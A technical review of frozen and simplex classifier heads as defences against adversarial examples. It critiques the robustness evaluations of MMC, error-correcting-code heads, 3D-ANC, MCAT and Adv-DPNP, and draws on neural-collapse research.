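Pang and colleagues adapted PGD to MMC by maximising the squared distance between the feature and its own class centre instead of cross-entropy, so softmax saturation cannot explain the 24.8% they reported.

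Tramèr and colleagues write in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the MMC paper used standard cross-entropy attacks and contained no adaptive evaluation. That is wrong, since Pang and colleagues devote a section and an appendix to their adaptive objectives. But the criticism that the evaluation was too weak turned out to be right.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the MMC network's largest score was near 0 and the others were near −200. Those values fit scores defined as negative squared distances, because the squared distance between simplex centres is 222. Dividing the scores by a large constant lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. They took this as a warning sign, since rescaling should not affect a sound attack, but the scale of the scores was clearly not the whole problem.

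They then moved the features towards the centre of a wrong class, trying every wrong class in turn, and accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031. Pang and colleagues had already used the same distance to a wrong class's centre in their targeted attack, but they tried only one target class per image and measured 26.6% accuracy. If an image survived each target independently with that probability, fewer than one image in 100,000 would survive all nine. Real outcomes are correlated, but trying only one target gives the attacker much less power than the threat model allows.

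The untargeted attack had a different weakness. The gradient of the squared distance is zero when a feature is exactly at its centre, and it points along the small remaining error when the feature is slightly off. ResNet-32 has 64 feature dimensions, but only nine of them affect the scores of a simplex head. If the error points in a random direction, only about 14% of its squared length lies in those nine dimensions, so the attack begins by enlarging changes that mostly don't affect the scores.

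Pang and colleagues concluded from two tests that their result was reliable and not due to gradient masking. First, they ran PGD for 100 and 200 steps and found no further drop in accuracy. They also ran SPSA, which estimates gradients by comparing the loss at randomly altered inputs. Accuracy under untargeted SPSA fell from 57% to 37%, approaching the PGD result, as they increased the number of samples per estimate from 128 to 8,192.

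Both checks test how well the attack maximises its loss, but not whether the loss is the right one, because SPSA used the same distance objective as PGD. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. Distance from the correct centre is not consistent, because it also increases with changes that do not help cause a misclassification, and more steps or better gradient estimates do not fix this.

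A result in the MMC paper should have raised doubts about the clean-trained network's robustness. The paper's C&W attack, which used the difference between two distances, fooled that network with perturbations of average Euclidean length 0.17. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, such a perturbation changes each value by less than one level, while the PGD budget allows eight. Fooling the adversarially trained networks in the same table took average lengths of 0.63 to 0.85.

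The average was 0.07 for the cross-entropy network trained on clean images. The frozen head may therefore move the decision boundaries slightly further from the images, which would also fit the results with random noise. This makes no practical difference at the usual budget.

### Error-correcting codes

Verma and Swami proposed a related kind of frozen head in 2019. They gave each class a fixed string of zeros and ones, called a codeword, and trained several binary classifiers to output one digit each. The system predicts the class whose codeword is closest to the combined output. If the codewords differ in many digits, a few wrong digits should not change the prediction, just as an error-correcting code can recover a damaged message.

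They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, without adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to under 5%. They traced the apparent robustness to the way the code calculated its output. A sigmoid squeezed each classifier's output into the range from 0 to 1, and the code then took a logarithm, applied softmax and took another logarithm for the attack's loss. These operations are harmless in exact arithmetic but numerically very unstable, and they badly distorted the gradients. Removing the unnecessary operations and switching to a loss based on score differences brought accuracy below 20%. Repeated attacks targeting every wrong class produced the remaining drop.

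Verma and Swami's own results contained a clear sign of a problem. Their system still had nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is half the range of every colour value. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten equally common classes. Verma and Swami took the same results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the budget grew.

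The false figure also affected later comparisons. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reports up to 17.4 points more accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than Verma and Swami's system. Since that system has almost no robustness, we can learn little from the comparison about how robust the newer one is.

### Distance-based heads in 2026

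In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) revisited the idea that measuring distances makes a classifier robust. It compared an ordinary linear head with one that chooses the class with the nearest centre, both on a ResNet-34 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. Under AutoAttack's version of PGD, the linear head's accuracy collapsed at very small perturbation budgets, while the distance head's stayed high. The centres come from training rather than from a formula, so the comparison concerns the distance rule more than freezing.

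Wang explains the difference by how much a score changes relative to its original size. If a perturbation moves the feature $z$ by $e$, the relative changes in the two kinds of score are

$$\frac{|e\cdot w|}{|z\cdot w|} \;\text{ (inner product)}, \qquad \text{at most } \frac{\|e\|}{\|z-w\|} \;\text{ (distance)}.$$

In high dimensions, a feature is nearly perpendicular to most weight vectors, so $z \cdot w$ is close to zero and the first ratio can become very large.

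But the prediction depends on which class scores highest, not on the relative change in each score. If the correct class scores 100 and a perturbation raises a rival's score from 0.1 to 1, the rival's score has grown tenfold but the prediction stays the same. A distance head and a linear head that use the same vectors, all of equal length, make identical predictions on every perturbed image, however different their relative sensitivities are. Wang acknowledges that the analysis covers individual scores and leaves open the effect on the overall prediction.

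The ResNet-34 comparison is inconclusive too, because it uses only one type of attack. The clean-trained MMC network also looked robust under AutoAttack's PGD with cross-entropy loss, but had no robustness under the same algorithm with a different loss.

Wang was more careful with the method the paper proposes. An early version used a linear head to sort a batch of images into provisional classes, averaged the features in each class to get centres, and reclassified each image by its distance to those centres. Wang found that this version's apparent robustness was an artefact. The hard assignment of images to classes disrupted the attack's gradients, and perturbations computed against the linear head alone fooled the whole system.

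The final version therefore mixes these centres with running averages of each class's features from training. Wang tests it by attacking two stand-ins, the linear head alone and a smooth copy of the full method, and checking whether the perturbations also fool the real system. Wang also runs Square Attack directly on the real system and takes the lowest accuracy across the attacks as the result.

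By this measure, adding the method to adversarially trained networks improved ImageNet results by 1.5 to 2.7 points. The plain distance head did worse than the linear one. On the strongest ImageNet network, it lowered robust accuracy from 58.3% to 55.1% and clean accuracy from 78.5% to 76.5%. This contradicts the idea that distance-based classification is inherently robust.

Even the gains of the full method are uncertain. Wang ran 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100 to save computation, and left out the FAB attack, judging it too weak to threaten these models. The attacks on the new method also target stand-ins that only approximate it, while attacks on the original linear head target the real model, so the comparison favours the new method.

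### Checks for a reported robust accuracy

Readers can apply several checks to a published result without running any code:

- Accuracy should not depend heavily on the attack's loss. A sound evaluation tries cross-entropy, the training loss and a score-difference loss, and rescaling the scores should change nothing.
- An attacker with more freedom or information should not do worse. On CIFAR-100, the clean-trained MMC network failed this check, with 15.1% accuracy under targeted PGD and 21.9% under untargeted PGD. Gradient masking is also likely if one gradient step beats many, or if an attack without gradients beats one that uses them.
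- Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing or below as the budget grows. Under PGD at 16/255, the clean-trained orthogonal network still had 61.36%, about three times the figure for ordinary adversarial training.
- The reported figure should count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends. Two attacks that each leave 50% accuracy can leave anything from 0% to 50% together, depending on whether they fool the same images.

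Passing AutoAttack is a minimum requirement, as Croce and Hein say. AutoAttack would have exposed both clean-trained frozen heads immediately, but it can miss weaknesses specific to a new design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore calls for an adaptive attack as well, which the evaluator builds after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. If the designers change the defence in response, the evaluator has to build a new attack.

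## Simplex heads, learned and fixed

Whether a frozen simplex head constrains adversarial training depends on what a trainable head would have learned. If it would have learned a simplex anyway, fixing one in advance does little harm, and any benefit must come from having the correct angles early in training. Otherwise, the frozen head forces the encoder into an arrangement that training would not have produced.

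### Neural collapse

A classifier's loss keeps falling after the network has learned to classify every training image correctly, so developers often continue training well past that point. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the last layer then settles into a very regular arrangement, which they named neural collapse. Let $m_k$ be the mean feature vector of class $k$ over the training images and $m$ the mean over all classes. With equally many images per class, four properties emerge together:

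- NC1, variability collapse: the feature of every training image in class $k$ converges to $m_k$.
- NC2, simplex means: the centred class means $m_k - m$ approach equal lengths, and the cosine between any two approaches $-1/(K-1)$.
- NC3, self-duality: the weight vector $w_k$ comes to point in the same direction as $m_k - m$.
- NC4, nearest mean: the network predicts the class whose mean is closest to the feature.

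A preset simplex head imposes the angles of NC2 and NC3 from the first training step. MMC, which uses Max-Mahalanobis centres, also trains directly for NC1.

Papyan and colleagues explain the simplex by imagining an idealised designer who chooses the class means before random noise displaces each feature. As the noise shrinks, the probability of misclassification falls fastest if the means form a simplex. They list better robustness among the benefits of collapse, but the derivation does not cover adversarial examples, because an attacker picks the most harmful displacement, which random noise almost never produces.

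### Where adversarial training leads the head

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, measured the four properties under attack. They compared normal training, adversarial training and TRADES with $\beta = 6$. They trained VGG11, an older convolutional network, and a close variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Training lasted 400 passes through the data, and the training error reached zero well before the end. They ran each experiment three times. On CIFAR, the perturbation budget was either 8/255 in the maximum norm, with ten PGD steps of 2/255, or 128/255 in the Euclidean norm.

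The normally trained networks showed neural collapse on clean training images, as expected. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed the simplex arrangement, but PGD destroyed it and reduced accuracy to zero. Most perturbed features moved close to the direction of a wrong class's mean rather than scattering, and the angular error was small compared to the 96 degrees between class means. Su and colleagues call this cluster leaping. When they attacked each class's images with the next class in the list as the target, every attack succeeded, and the means of the perturbed features kept the angles of the simplex but not its equal lengths.

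A normally trained network therefore learns a simplex head on its own, but has no robustness. This helps explain why the clean-trained MMC network failed under stronger attacks. Its head had the same angles that ordinary training produces, and a small change in pixels could still move a feature from its encoder from one class to another.

The damage builds up inside the encoder. Su and colleagues built nearest-mean classifiers on early-layer features of the normally trained networks, and these classified about 40% of the perturbed images correctly. The perturbations targeted the whole network, so an attack on the early-layer classifier itself would probably reduce its accuracy much further. Still, the experiment shows that the features of perturbed images often remain in the correct class in the early layers and leave it before they reach the head.

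With adversarial training, by contrast, the networks classified all clean and perturbed training images correctly. Both sets of features collapsed, although the perturbed features stayed more spread out around their class means. The simplices formed by the clean and perturbed class means coincided. The angle between a class's clean mean and its perturbed mean grew early in training, when clean clusters had formed and attacks began to break them, and then fell towards zero.

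Both terms of the TRADES loss approached zero, but the measures of collapse were about ten times as large as with adversarial training, and neither the clean nor the perturbed features came close to a simplex. Su and colleagues conclude that robust classification does not require neural collapse. The results on CIFAR-100, on ImageNette and with the Euclidean budget followed the same pattern.

These results are for training images. On test images, the features of normally trained networks do not collapse, and those of robustly trained networks are even further from collapsing. Late in adversarial training, robust test accuracy rose somewhat while the test features moved away from the simplex, so better robustness does not always come with a closer fit to the simplex.

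### Fixing the directions

For adversarial training with cross-entropy and balanced classes, the experiments support the earlier argument that freezing a simplex head does not raise the lowest attainable training loss. The trainable head reaches the same angles between its class vectors. It can then differ from the frozen head only in orientation, which a flexible encoder can compensate for, and in the length of those vectors.

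The same finding limits what we can expect to gain from freezing the head, because a frozen simplex head and a learned one should be nearly equivalent after 400 passes. They could still differ earlier, which matters in practice because developers stop training near the peak of robust test accuracy to avoid robust overfitting. At that point, a trainable head may still be far from a simplex, whereas a frozen one has had a simplex's angles from the start. Su and colleagues' results do not show whether that is an advantage.

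Freezing the head as a simplex imposes an arrangement that TRADES training does not reach by itself. The encoder can probably still bring the loss close to zero, but there is less reason to assume that replacing the learned head with a fixed one is harmless.

Neural collapse is also a weaker condition than the one MMC imposes. NC2 describes class means after the overall mean is subtracted, so non-negative ReLU features can satisfy it, whereas MMC pulls the raw features to the class vectors.

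### Fixing the length

The length of the head's vectors is harder to choose in advance. Cao, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Prevalence of simplex compression in adversarial deep neural networks*, found that the simplex shrinks under adversarial training, and shrinks more as the perturbation budget grows. They observed this compression across a wide range of models and datasets, and give a theoretical account of it.

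A two-class calculation, separate from their theory, shows one way in which cross-entropy can favour a smaller simplex. Suppose that under the worst permitted perturbation the correct class leads by $g$ on most images, but trails by $g$ on a fraction $q$ of them. The mean loss is

$$(1-q)\log(1+e^{-g}) + q\log(1+e^{g}),$$

which is lowest at $g = \log\frac{1-q}{q}$. If the attacker flips 5% of the images, the best gap is 2.9. If a larger budget flips 30%, it is 0.85. Confident scores become expensive when more of them are wrong. The calculation does not apply once the network classifies every perturbed training image correctly, so it cannot be the full explanation for networks like those of Su and colleagues.

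What compression means for a frozen head depends on the loss:

- With cross-entropy, the encoder can compensate. Halving the length of every feature has the same effect on the scores as halving every weight vector, so the features can shrink even though the head can't.
- With the squared distance, the loss pulls every feature out to the preset length, whatever the budget. The length mattered little in Xu and colleagues' experiments, which is plausible, because scaling features and centres together changes the size of the loss but no prediction.
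- With features of fixed length, the head's length caps the score differences. The encoder can lower them only by turning the feature away from its class vector.

A cautious design would therefore fix the directions and either train a single scale factor, as Hoffer and colleagues did for clean images, or retune the length for each budget.

No published experiment appears to test these predictions directly on CIFAR or ImageNet. A direct test would require adversarially training two networks with the same loss that differ only in the head, one trainable and the other a frozen simplex, and running AutoAttack on both. The MMC experiments came closest, but they changed both the loss and the head.

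### 3D-ANC: a fixed simplex for point clouds

*3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) is a more recent defence that uses the frozen simplex to classify 3D point clouds, which represent an object by the coordinates of points on its surface. Each cloud has 2,048 points, scaled to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. An attacker can shift, add or delete points.

Huang and colleagues replace the learned head with a randomly oriented simplex and train the encoder with Yang and colleagues' dot-regression loss. If the weight vectors have length $c$ and the features a length of at most $r$, the highest possible score is $rc$, and the loss and its gradient are

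$$L_{\mathrm{dot}} = \frac{(w_y\cdot z - rc)^2}{2rc}, \qquad \nabla_z L_{\mathrm{dot}} = -\Big(1-\frac{w_y\cdot z}{rc}\Big)\,w_y .$$

For a feature of full length at an angle $\theta$ to $w_y$, the bracket equals $1-\cos\theta$.

The loss is closely related to MMC's squared distance. If features and weight vectors all have length $c$, the two losses are

$$L_{\mathrm{dot}} = \tfrac12 c^2(1-\cos\theta)^2, \qquad L_{\mathrm{dist}} = c^2(1-\cos\theta).$$

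The two losses rank features identically but differ in how strongly they pull features toward the class vector. At 90 degrees from that vector, both losses change equally fast with the angle. At 10 degrees, dot-regression changes 66 times more slowly than the other loss, so it corrects features that are far from the class vector but does little to tighten a cluster already near it.

Two further components address problems with the data. The main dataset, ModelNet40, has 9,843 training objects in 40 classes of very unequal size. It has about 900 chairs but fewer than a tenth as many bowls. Some classes also have nearly the same shape, such as desks and tables, or night stands and dressers.

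The first component, representation-balanced learning, makes the orientation of the simplex trainable. The optimiser can rotate the whole head but cannot change the lengths of its weight vectors or the angles between them, so the complete 3D-ANC method freezes the head's shape but not its weights. A flexible encoder could instead rotate its features to match a fixed head, so any benefit probably comes from faster training, as in *Guiding Neural Collapse*, or from finding an orientation that suits non-negative features.

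The second component, the feature direction loss, uses the actual class means:

$$L_{\mathrm{FDL}} = -\cos(z, m_y) + \cos(z, m_j),$$

where $j$ is the wrong class with the closest mean. It pulls the feature towards the mean of its own class and pushes it away from the most similar rival. Training runs for 60 passes. The loss joins after ten, with a weight of 5, and the trainer recomputes the means before each pass.

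### Results and ablations

Huang and colleagues tested three encoders: PointNet, which processes each point separately before combining them; DGCNN, which builds a graph of neighbouring points; and PCT, a transformer. The main test uses five attacks. IFGM takes repeated gradient steps, G3-Pert shifts all points slightly, G3-Add adds 256 points, Drop deletes 200, and AdvPC searches for perturbations using an autoencoder. Four more attacks (KNN, GeoA3, SI and HiT) are designed to keep the object's shape looking natural.

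The table gives percentage accuracy on ModelNet40. "Frozen head only" leaves out the learned rotation and the feature direction loss. The last column shows each encoder's accuracy under the most successful of the nine attacks, which is SI in every case.

| Encoder | Clean, learned head | Clean, 3D-ANC | Five attacks, learned head | Five attacks, frozen head only | Five attacks, 3D-ANC | Worst of nine, 3D-ANC |
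|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 86.2 | 87.1 | 39.5 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 53.0 |
| DGCNN | 88.9 | 90.9 | 27.2 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 28.4 |
| PCT | 89.6 | 91.0 | 47.5 | 75.8 | 77.3 | 24.6 |

The frozen head and its loss account for 38.1 of the 39.3 points of improvement for PointNet, 47.5 of 53.7 for DGCNN and 28.3 of 29.8 for PCT. Without the other components, clean accuracy falls by 0.6 points for PointNet and 2.2 for DGCNN, and rises by 0.9 for PCT.

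Neither added component improves accuracy under attack for every encoder when used alone. With PointNet, the learned rotation raises clean accuracy to 89.9% but lowers the average under attack by 3.6 points compared with the frozen head alone. With DGCNN, it lowers that average by 9.5 points. The feature direction loss alone lowers the average under attack by 6.4 points for PointNet and raises it by about one point for the other two encoders. Using both components gives the best average under attack for all three. Huang and colleagues suggest that the direction loss relies on accurate class means, which the rotation helps to provide.

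On ShapeNet, a larger dataset, average accuracy under the five attacks rises from 25.6% to 67.7% for PointNet, from 22.5% to 68.3% for DGCNN and from 26.2% to 58.2% for PCT. Clean accuracy drops by 4.5 points for PointNet and 1.5 for PCT, and rises by 1.5 for DGCNN.

### How far to trust the 3D-ANC results

3D-ANC does not use adversarial training. Its training algorithm uses only clean point clouds, and the paper uses perturbed clouds only for evaluation and to train rival defences. It therefore belongs with the frozen heads trained on clean images, which also looked robust until stronger attacks reduced their accuracy to almost zero.

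3D-ANC's headline figures average over attacks, but an attacker can choose the most effective one. Under SI alone, the DGCNN version drops from 80.9% to 28.4%. Its robust accuracy can't be higher than that, and is lower if other attacks fool point clouds that SI does not. Judged by the worst single attack, 3D-ANC still beats the other defences on PointNet and DGCNN. On PCT it does worse than PAGN, a defence trained on generated perturbations, whose accuracy stays at or above 33.9% under each of the nine attacks.

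Several of the attacks are also too weak to be informative. Without a defence, PointNet keeps 64.4% accuracy under G3-Pert, PCT keeps 82.9% under Drop, and DGCNN keeps 70.1% under HiT. In image classification, a competent attack at the usual budget reduces an undefended network's accuracy to nearly zero. Deleting 200 of 2,048 points may be a mild change, but if so, surviving it is little evidence that a defence works.

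The scale of the scores may make some attacks even weaker. G3-Pert and G3-Add minimise a classification term plus a penalty on the size of the perturbation, with a fixed balance between the two. The weight vectors in 3D-ANC's head have length 1, so if the bound on the features is also small, score differences are far smaller than in an ordinary network, and the classification term shrinks with them. The penalty then dominates, and the attack produces a smaller perturbation than it would on an ordinary network. Huang and colleagues tuned the attacks on a small validation set but do not report retuning this balance for their own head.

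At test time, 3D-ANC also filters each point cloud by deleting points that lie unusually far from their two nearest neighbours. This filter alone raises the undefended PointNet's accuracy under IFGM from 1.6% to 23.6%. The evaluation includes no attack designed to get past the filter and the head together. Such an attack could push the features towards each wrong class's vector in turn, as the attack that broke MMC did, while also including the filter in the calculation.

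The comparison with adversarial training is weak evidence about the merits of either approach. The baseline was trained on IFGM examples, yet its accuracy under IFGM is only 15.1% on PointNet and 5.1% on PCT, where the undefended network reaches 7.4%. Adversarial training normally protects best against the attack used in training, so this baseline was probably poorly trained.

Huang and colleagues also point to a correlation between robustness and how well the clean features separate. They measure separation with the silhouette coefficient, which compares a point's average distance to its own class with its distance to the nearest other class. Good separation does not guarantee robustness, however. Su and colleagues' normally trained networks separated their training features almost perfectly but misclassified every image under PGD attack.

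### A penalty instead of a frozen head

The best theoretical reason to control the head's geometry applies when class sizes are unequal. In a trainable head, images of the common classes push the weight vectors of all rare classes away from the same features, and the rare classes have few images of their own to counteract this. Their weight vectors therefore drift towards one another, and freezing the head prevents this.

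*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, from May 2026, takes a softer approach. Its method, MCAT, keeps the head trainable and adds a penalty for departing from a simplex. Xu, Li and Yang had proposed a similar weight penalty for balanced classes in 2020. Written out for pairs of class vectors, the penalty is

$$R = \sum_{i,j}\big(w_i\cdot w_j - a\,[i=j] - b\big)^2 .$$

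It is zero when every weight vector has squared length $a+b$ and every pair has inner product $b$. For a simplex whose vectors have length $c$, this requires $a = c^2K/(K-1)$ and $b = -c^2/(K-1)$. Setting $b = 0$ would favour orthogonal vectors instead.

The second part of MCAT changes the training attack. For each class, a small generator network learns to produce typical clean features and is then frozen. The attack maximises the classification loss minus a penalty for moving the feature away from the generator's possible outputs, which favours perturbations whose features still resemble the class. The generator's training loss, as stated in the paper, compares randomly drawn outputs with randomly drawn features. Always outputting the class mean minimises this loss, so the penalty may amount to little more than the squared distance to a fixed class centre.

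### The margin theorem

The theorem in support of the simplex assumes that features and weight vectors have length 1 and that no permitted perturbation moves a feature by more than $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ describes how sensitive the encoder is. If $\theta$ is the smallest angle between two class vectors, the theorem says that the prediction cannot change as long as

$$L\varepsilon < \sin(\theta/2).$$

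This cannot be true of every image. A feature close to a decision boundary can cross it after a tiny displacement, however large the angle between class vectors. The theorem needs the unstated assumption that the clean feature lies exactly on its class vector. The proof also loses a factor of two in its last step, so it supports only half the stated bound.

With the missing assumption, the full bound does hold. The correct class then leads a rival at angle $\theta$ by $1-\cos\theta = 2\sin^2(\theta/2)$. A displacement of length $L\varepsilon$ can reduce this lead by at most

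$$\|w_y-w_k\|\,L\varepsilon = 2\sin(\theta/2)\,L\varepsilon ,$$

so the lead stays positive whenever $L\varepsilon$ is below $\sin(\theta/2)$.

For a hundred classes, the bound is 0.711 with a simplex and 0.707 with orthogonal vectors. It falls to 0.259 for two rare classes that have drifted to within 30 degrees of each other. The benefit comes from keeping rare classes apart, and using an exact simplex adds almost nothing.

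### Accuracy on long-tailed images

The main experiments use versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. On the long-tailed CIFAR-100, MCAT reaches 62.3% clean accuracy and 34.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 55.3% and 24.6% for ordinary adversarial training. The best rival method, which adds self-distillation, reaches 60.1% and 31.5%.

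These totals mostly reflect the common classes. The MCAT paper also reports accuracy averaged over classes, which for adversarial training is 39.8% on clean images instead of 55.3%. On a test set with equally many images per class the two figures would be identical, so the test set must be imbalanced too. The class averages are more informative, and the ablation on CIFAR-100 gives them in per cent, as means of three runs:

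| Training | Clean, class average | AutoAttack, class average | AutoAttack, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40.6 | 17.3 | 12.1 |
| With the modified attack penalty | 42.1 | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| With the simplex penalty | 45.3 | 21.8 | 14.9 |
| Both (MCAT) | 51.8 | 27.4 | 20.0 |

The simplex penalty alone adds 4.7 points on clean images and 4.5 under AutoAttack. Both gains are far larger than the standard deviation between runs, which is about half a point. On the rare classes the penalty adds 2.8 points, less than the other component does. Raising the penalty's weight widened the smallest angle between class vectors and improved robustness on rare classes until the gains levelled off.

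The two components together add 11.2 points of clean accuracy, almost twice the sum of their separate gains, and the paper does not explain why. It also does not test a frozen simplex head, for which the penalty would be zero from the start. That would show whether the head needs to be trained at all once its angles are right.

The baseline's figures are identical to those the paper lists for TRADES, which did not produce a simplex even on Su and colleagues' balanced data. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving TRADES a geometry it lacks even on balanced data, rather than from repairing the effects of imbalance. Running the same ablation on balanced CIFAR-100 would separate the two explanations.

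## A head that learns from clean inputs only: Adv-DPNP

MCAT trains the head on every image and penalises poor angles. Adv-DPNP (Adversarial Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes) trains the head only on clean images, while both clean and perturbed images train the encoder. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) present the method in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*. On CIFAR-10, it scores about a point higher than ordinary adversarial training, both on clean images and under AutoAttack. The paper does not test whether locking the head against perturbed images causes this gain, and its published training algorithm does not fully lock the head.

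### Two branches

In each training step, Adv-DPNP draws a batch of clean images and uses PGD to make a perturbed copy of each. Both sets pass through the same encoder and head. The gradient from the clean images updates the encoder and the head, while the gradient from the perturbed copies updates only the encoder. This restriction applies only during training, so the finished network is an ordinary encoder with a linear head.

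Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues give each class a single vector $w_k$, called a prototype, that serves as both its weight vector and its class centre. The idea comes from a method for clean images described in Zarei-Sabzevar and Harati's *A Deep Positive-Negative Prototype Approach to Integrated Prototypical Discriminative Learning* (2025). The "negative" prototype of a class is the prototype of its nearest rival, so the method adds no weights to the network.

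The prototypes have length $c = 40$, and the score divides the inner product by that length:

$$s_k = \frac{w_k\cdot z}{c} .$$

A feature exactly on its prototype therefore gives its own class a score of 40. The trainer resets the lengths only at the start of each pass through the data, so they can drift during the roughly 390 batches in between.

The lock is there because perturbed images might drag the prototypes out of place. Pang, Yang and colleagues explain in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) how this could happen. If an attack makes the features of a dog picture resemble a cat's, ordinary adversarial training adds part of that feature vector to the dog weights, which pulls them towards the cat weights. Pang and colleagues argue that this makes the weights oscillate during training.

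But the same update subtracts part of the feature vector from the cat weights, which moves the decision boundary so that the perturbed dog is more likely to be classified as a dog. This may be what a robust head needs to learn. In a related setting, *Robustness through Cognitive Dissociation Mitigation in Contrastive Adversarial Training* (2022) trained an encoder alongside a linear classifier and used the classifier to generate the attacks. Training this classifier on perturbed images gave higher clean and robust accuracy than training it on clean ones.

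### The loss

For a batch of $N$ images, with $x'$ as the perturbed copy of $x$, the loss is

$$L = \lambda_{\mathrm{rep}} L_{\mathrm{rep}} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[L_{\mathrm{proto}}(x,y) + L_{\mathrm{proto}}(x',y) + \lambda_{\mathrm{agr}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big].$$

The prototype loss combines cross-entropy with a squared pull towards the correct prototype, as in MMC:

$$L_{\mathrm{proto}}(x,y) = L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x,y) + \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{pull}}}{2}\,\|z-w_y\|^2 .$$

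Unlike MMC's centres, the prototypes can move towards the features, but the cross-entropy and the repeated resetting of the prototypes' length keep the prototypes and features from shrinking to zero. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the feature is never longer than 2, because the score uses prototypes scaled to length 1. Even at its CIFAR-10 weight of 0.1, the pull exceeds that limit for any feature more than 20 units from its prototype.

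The repulsion term pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival, $w_{r(j)}$. Written out over the feature coordinates $i$, it is

$$L_{\mathrm{rep}} = -\frac1K\sum_{j}\sum_i \sqrt{\big|w_{j,i}-w_{r(j),i}\big|} .$$

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues chose the square root because its slope is steepest near zero, so close prototypes repel each other most strongly. The square root also makes the term reward dense prototypes, like the weight vectors of Xu, Li and Yang, much more than exact simplex angles, an effect the paper does not discuss. For example, two orthogonal prototypes of length 40 are 56.6 units apart. The inner sum is 12.6 if the whole difference lies in two coordinates, but about 810 if it is spread evenly over 512. Widening the angle from 90 degrees to that of a ten-class simplex increases the sum by less than 3%.

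The last term penalises disagreement between the clean and perturbed predictions, using the same divergence as TRADES. Its weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{agr}}$ is 2 on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on CIFAR-100. The pull and repulsion weights are both 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and are 0.3 and 3 respectively on CIFAR-100.

### Which gradients reach the head

The paper's text states that prototypes receive gradients only from clean data. But the prototype update in its printed algorithm includes the agreement term, which depends on the perturbed images.

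| Term | Updates encoder | Updates head, according to the text | Updates head, according to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy and pull, clean image | yes | yes | yes |
| Cross-entropy and pull, perturbed image | yes | no | no |
| Repulsion | no | yes | yes |
| Agreement | yes | no | yes |

Differentiating the agreement term shows how much this matters. With $p$ and $p'$ for the clean and perturbed probabilities, and $z$ and $z'$ for the features, its gradient with respect to the prototype of class $k$ is

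$$\nabla_{w_k}\mathrm{KL} = \frac1c\Big[(p'_k-p_k)\,z' + p_k\Big(\log\frac{p_k}{p'_k}-\mathrm{KL}\Big)z\Big].$$

If the network is nearly certain of the correct class on the clean image, the part with $z$ vanishes and the part with $z'$ becomes $(p'_k-[k=y])\,z'/c$. This is the cross-entropy update from perturbed images, which the head should not receive. Because the agreement term has twice the weight of cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, the printed algorithm would apply that update to the head at double strength. Robust networks are rarely so certain, so the actual effect is probably smaller.

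Blocking the head's gradient only while the perturbed image passes through would leave the part of the agreement gradient that contains $z$. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one has a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.4 on the perturbed one. In units of $1/c$, the clean cross-entropy adds $0.2z$ to the correct prototype, while the remaining agreement gradient subtracts $0.57z$, so the head would learn to be less confident on clean images. To train the head on clean images alone, the trainer has to exclude the agreement term from the head's update entirely.

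The paper links to a public code repository. How that code handles the agreement term determines whether the head in the published results learned only from clean inputs or also from adversarial ones.

With a true lock, the encoder minimises the total loss, while the head minimises only the clean and repulsion terms. The two can converge to a point that does not minimise the total loss, so any benefit must come from easier training or better generalisation, as with a fully frozen head.

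### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 per method for 110 epochs, using ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the same budget. Hypersphere embedding, explained below, is the method of Pang, Yang and colleagues.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-20 | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD-20 | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
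|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.78 | 52.75 | 48.20 | 57.91 | 29.17 | 24.98 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 80.28 | 50.77 | 47.29 | 57.11 | 29.35 | 25.73 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 81.38 | 53.18 | 49.00 | 57.99 | 30.17 | 25.06 |
| MART | 79.60 | 51.94 | 48.18 | 53.64 | 29.46 | 25.61 |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63 | 53.68 | 49.18 | 59.77 | 30.80 | 25.39 |

On CIFAR-10, Adv-DPNP beats adversarial training by 0.85 points on clean images and 0.98 points under AutoAttack. It is about as robust as TRADES, with 3.25 points more clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is the highest by 1.8 points, but hypersphere embedding and MART are more robust by 0.3 and 0.2 points, differences smaller than the sampling error of about 0.4.

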